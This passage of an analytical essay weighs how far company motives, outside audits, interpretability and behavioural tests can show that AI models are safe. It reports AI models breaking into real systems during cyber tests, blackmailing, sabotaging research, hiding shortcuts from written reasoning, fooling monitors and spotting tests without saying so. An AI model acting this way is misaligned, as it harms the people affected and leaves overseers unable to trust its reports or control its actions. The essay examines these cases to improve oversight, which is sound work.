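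Several companies have also promised to let outsiders check on them. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen judged that the companies' calls for oversight had led to no new laws or real enforcement.

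The accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

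Anyone can check in January whether the companies have met the first deadline, which makes this a better promise than most. It is harder to say whether the audits will reveal anything. Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on them. The housing agency's audit was convincing because the auditor picked the cases and published the results. If the AI companies' auditors can do the same, the accord could give the public a regular check on whether companies do what they say. Outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place if the companies choose what the auditors see and keep the reports private. In the American surveys of automated decisions, knowing that an audit had taken place helped the companies very little.

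Amodei's proposal is stricter on this point because government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. A company paying for a test could then no longer simply pick a friendly tester.

### Trust in the country behind the company

Most users will never read an audit, a system card or an essay by a chief executive, so they have to judge an AI product by other signs, such as the government behind it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. It also found that people view AI differently in settings they associate with care, such as health, than in those they associate with control, such as policing.

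*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) studied this among 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Early in 2025, participants rated their cognitive and affective trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT. Cognitive trust was about competence and reliability. Affective trust was more personal, and included whether people would share their feelings with the model and expected it to support them. Participants also rated their trust in how the Chinese government handles AI. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on this measure.

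| Trust in the product (1–5) | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who distrusted the government rated the two products about the same. Those who trusted it preferred DeepSeek, especially on the more personal measure. They also rated ChatGPT slightly higher than the distrustful group did, so some of them may be trusting in general, but that can't explain the wider gap between the products.

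Some of the questions about government were close to questions about motive, such as whether AI policies were "genuinely implemented, not merely for show". Others were about ability, such as whether the government could mobilise resources, so the study can't show whether beliefs about motive or ability mattered. The finding is also a correlation, and national pride, for example, could make someone think well of both the government and a Chinese product. Many participants were students of about 19, and some people in China may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey.

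Even so, the result is awkward for companies that hope to earn trust through disclosure. People with different views of the government rated the same two products differently, and a longer system card from either company would do little to change those views. People in Singapore gave imaginary AI companies a lot of credit for explaining their technology, but those companies, unlike real ones, had no nationality or history. A loyal Chinese user may trust DeepSeek more because the Chinese government regulates it, while a sceptic in Beijing or someone in Washington may trust it less for the same reason.

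## Do a laboratory's good motives show that its AI is safe?

A company can sincerely want to build a safe AI model and still build one that does harm. Outsiders can use evidence of good motives to predict what the company will try to do, but they need evidence about the model to know whether it succeeded. Experts can now find some faults by looking inside a model, though they can't yet certify that one is safe. Motives also matter when the public has to decide which experts to believe.

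### Where the comparison with other institutions weakens

AI companies have less control over what they make than judges or benefits agencies do. A judge who tries to be impartial may still get a case wrong, but knows what the decision was, and a benefits agency can look up its own rule on late forms. An AI company chooses the training material and rewards the behaviour it wants, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody chose, and the company may not notice for months.

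Vaccines are a closer comparison than courts or the police. A health authority's good intentions don't make a vaccine safe, which is why researchers run trials.

Some invented figures show how little motives can settle. Suppose a company that tries hard to make its model safe succeeds 70 per cent of the time. One that doesn't try ends up with a safe model 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because customers dislike badly behaved ones. Then:

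chance that the model is safe = (chance the company tries × 0.7) + (chance it doesn't × 0.4)

If you think the company is as likely to try to make its AI safe as not, the chance that the AI is safe is 55 per cent. Strong evidence of good motives might make you 90 per cent sure that the company tries, which raises the chance to 67 per cent. Complete certainty about its motives would raise it only to 70 per cent. To be more confident, you would have to know something about the model or the company's methods.

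In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

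The assessment is fairly good evidence of Anthropic's honesty. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this more flattering account and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements. But it also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The assessment could reasonably raise a reader's opinion of the company while lowering their opinion of its models.

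Other companies have the same problem. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other things. Its four case studies were selected, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

No company can train a model on every situation it will meet, so what the model learns in training has to carry over to new ones. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

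Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
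| Similar examples that also gave good reasons for resisting | About 3% |
| A much larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most impressive because the training conversations were so unlike the test: the person asking for advice had the dilemma, and the model only had to discuss it. This training also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test reduced misconduct in the test but didn't improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the misconduct that would reveal a problem without fixing most of the problem itself.

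AI systems can now devise some of these fixes themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the agents could measure their progress on each problem with existing public tests. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real, so nobody knew there was a problem to fix.

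All of this is compatible with Lindsey's view. Training sometimes generalizes well beyond the situations it covered, but developers can't reliably predict when, so a sincere company can be wrong about its own model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic writing as evhub (2025), thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

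### Looking inside a model

If developers can't predict what training will produce, they could try to inspect the result. Amodei argued for this in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that dangers such as deception are hard to find or rule out while models remain opaque, and that companies might build extremely powerful models before anyone understood how they worked. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's faults. Longterm Wiki summarises Anthropic's goal as reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

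Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer would be much easier, but that reasoning may omit what drove the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic found that some of its automated monitors would have missed the worst of the cybersecurity incidents because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

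A newer method translates a model's internal state into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode its state at each point.
2. A copy of the model turns one of these lists into a short description in English.
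3. A second copy receives only the description and has to reconstruct the original numbers.
4. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions should become more informative.

For example, when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet, the descriptions showed it planning to end with "rabbit". In an audit before the model's release, the descriptions revealed cases in which it seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that they showed this on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding test.

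Anthropic later used the method to investigate whether Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of the four incidents, had really taken the internet for a simulation. The model's written reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the translated activations indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool looked for activations like those that usually come before words such as "perhaps". It found them at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

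Anthropic says these results alone don't settle whether the model knew the truth and lied about it, partly because the descriptions can include made-up details. Even an accurate description of the model's internal state might mention that the websites were real, because they looked real, when the model had concluded the opposite. Interpreting the 19 per cent figure requires knowing how often the tool reports a real environment when a model is in an ordinary simulation.

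### How much assurance can this give?

Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is greater urgency, since newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The change makes a complete account of a leading model less likely to arrive soon, though it doesn't mean that interpretability has failed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper with authors from across the field, had already reviewed what remained unsolved.

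Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had come to believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, called neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks they misread the early evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model, but ordinary improvements to the design made nearly all of them understandable. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

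testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether interpretability techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, although some probably do. Also, even if you knew what each neuron does, you couldn't predict from that how billions of them will behave together in an untested situation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

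| What an auditor might ask | What interpretability could offer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the model recognise tests without saying so? | Useful evidence that other methods can check |
| Is it hiding a behaviour or some knowledge? | Some successes, mostly on altered or openly available models |
| Why did it misbehave in a particular incident? | Hints |
| Is it free of dangerous behaviour? | No answer |

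So far, interpretability is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Some sceptics think it can't succeed in any meaningful sense. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging the field claim by claim instead, which seems wise because the answers in the table differ so much.

### Who should check what?

Few people could follow the argument about neurons. One solution is for experts and auditors to examine how models work and behave, while the public judges the institutions that vouch for the models. This resembles Knowles and Richards's proposal to base public trust on visible enforcement. The public would need to know who pays the examiners, what they can see, whether they can publish bad news and what happens when they do.

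Anthropic's investigation shows why outside examiners are worth having. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, found three incidents. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently, and discovered a fourth while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

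You can judge Anthropic's arrangement with METR without understanding activations. It is a good sign that METR can look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But the first agreement lasts only eight weeks, and METR can't extend it without Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

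However, dividing the work can't make up for missing knowledge. An auditor of the housing agency can count wrong refusals because the law defines who qualifies, but an auditor of a leading AI model has no complete list of faults to look for and no tool that would find them all. An honest auditor could therefore unknowingly approve a dangerous model, for the same reason that an honest company could build one.

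### Auditors have motives too

The examiners have interests of their own. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Companies that sell interpretability or models benefit if people believe models are easy to understand. This doesn't make Cammarata wrong, but if OpenAI bought Goodfire, the public could no longer count Goodfire as an independent check on OpenAI.

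Much of the other research has the same weakness. Anthropic built both the models that misbehaved and the tools it used to investigate them, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR is independent, but it has a reason to go easy on a company that might otherwise give it less access next time.

As with regulators, the public still has to judge the examiners' motives, but examiners with different interests can check one another. Anthropic has published the record of the worst incident, so a critic can look for anything the company played down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of their tool for openly available models, so other researchers can find out how often the tool invents things without trusting Anthropic. Goldman's argument about experts who copy one another suggests that a second opinion from a company's business partner would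 be worth much less.

### Could behavioural tests replace both kinds of transparency?

People trust a car's brakes because someone has tested them, and few know how brakes work or care why the manufacturer makes them. Perhaps people should treat AI models the same way. If a model behaves well in enough tests, its internal workings and its maker's motives would not matter much.

Anthropic's investigation gives this view some support, because the company learned more from simple behavioural experiments, which did not involve looking inside the model, than from the interpretability tools. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with small changes. At one point, when they added evidence that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, yet it carried on about as often as before. Reminding the model of the limits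 of its task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately beforehand, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

A single test can still be misleading. Another model in the incidents stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays.

Repeating a behavioural test won't help if the model detects that it is a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in one set of tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers altered its internal activations to suppress this recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time, according to Nanda and colleagues. Medical researchers don't have this problem, because a vaccine can't detect that it is in a trial. In Sonnet 4.5's case, testers needed interpretability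 to get a meaningful result from a behavioural test.

Anthropic faces a similar uncertainty about its newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

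The value of test results as evidence also depends on the company's honesty. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in its blackmail test. The model then hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Anyone who saw only the test score would have overestimated how well the model behaved. Outside testers can keep their questions secret, but they still rely on the company to tell them what it trained the model on, which a company with worse motives might not do.
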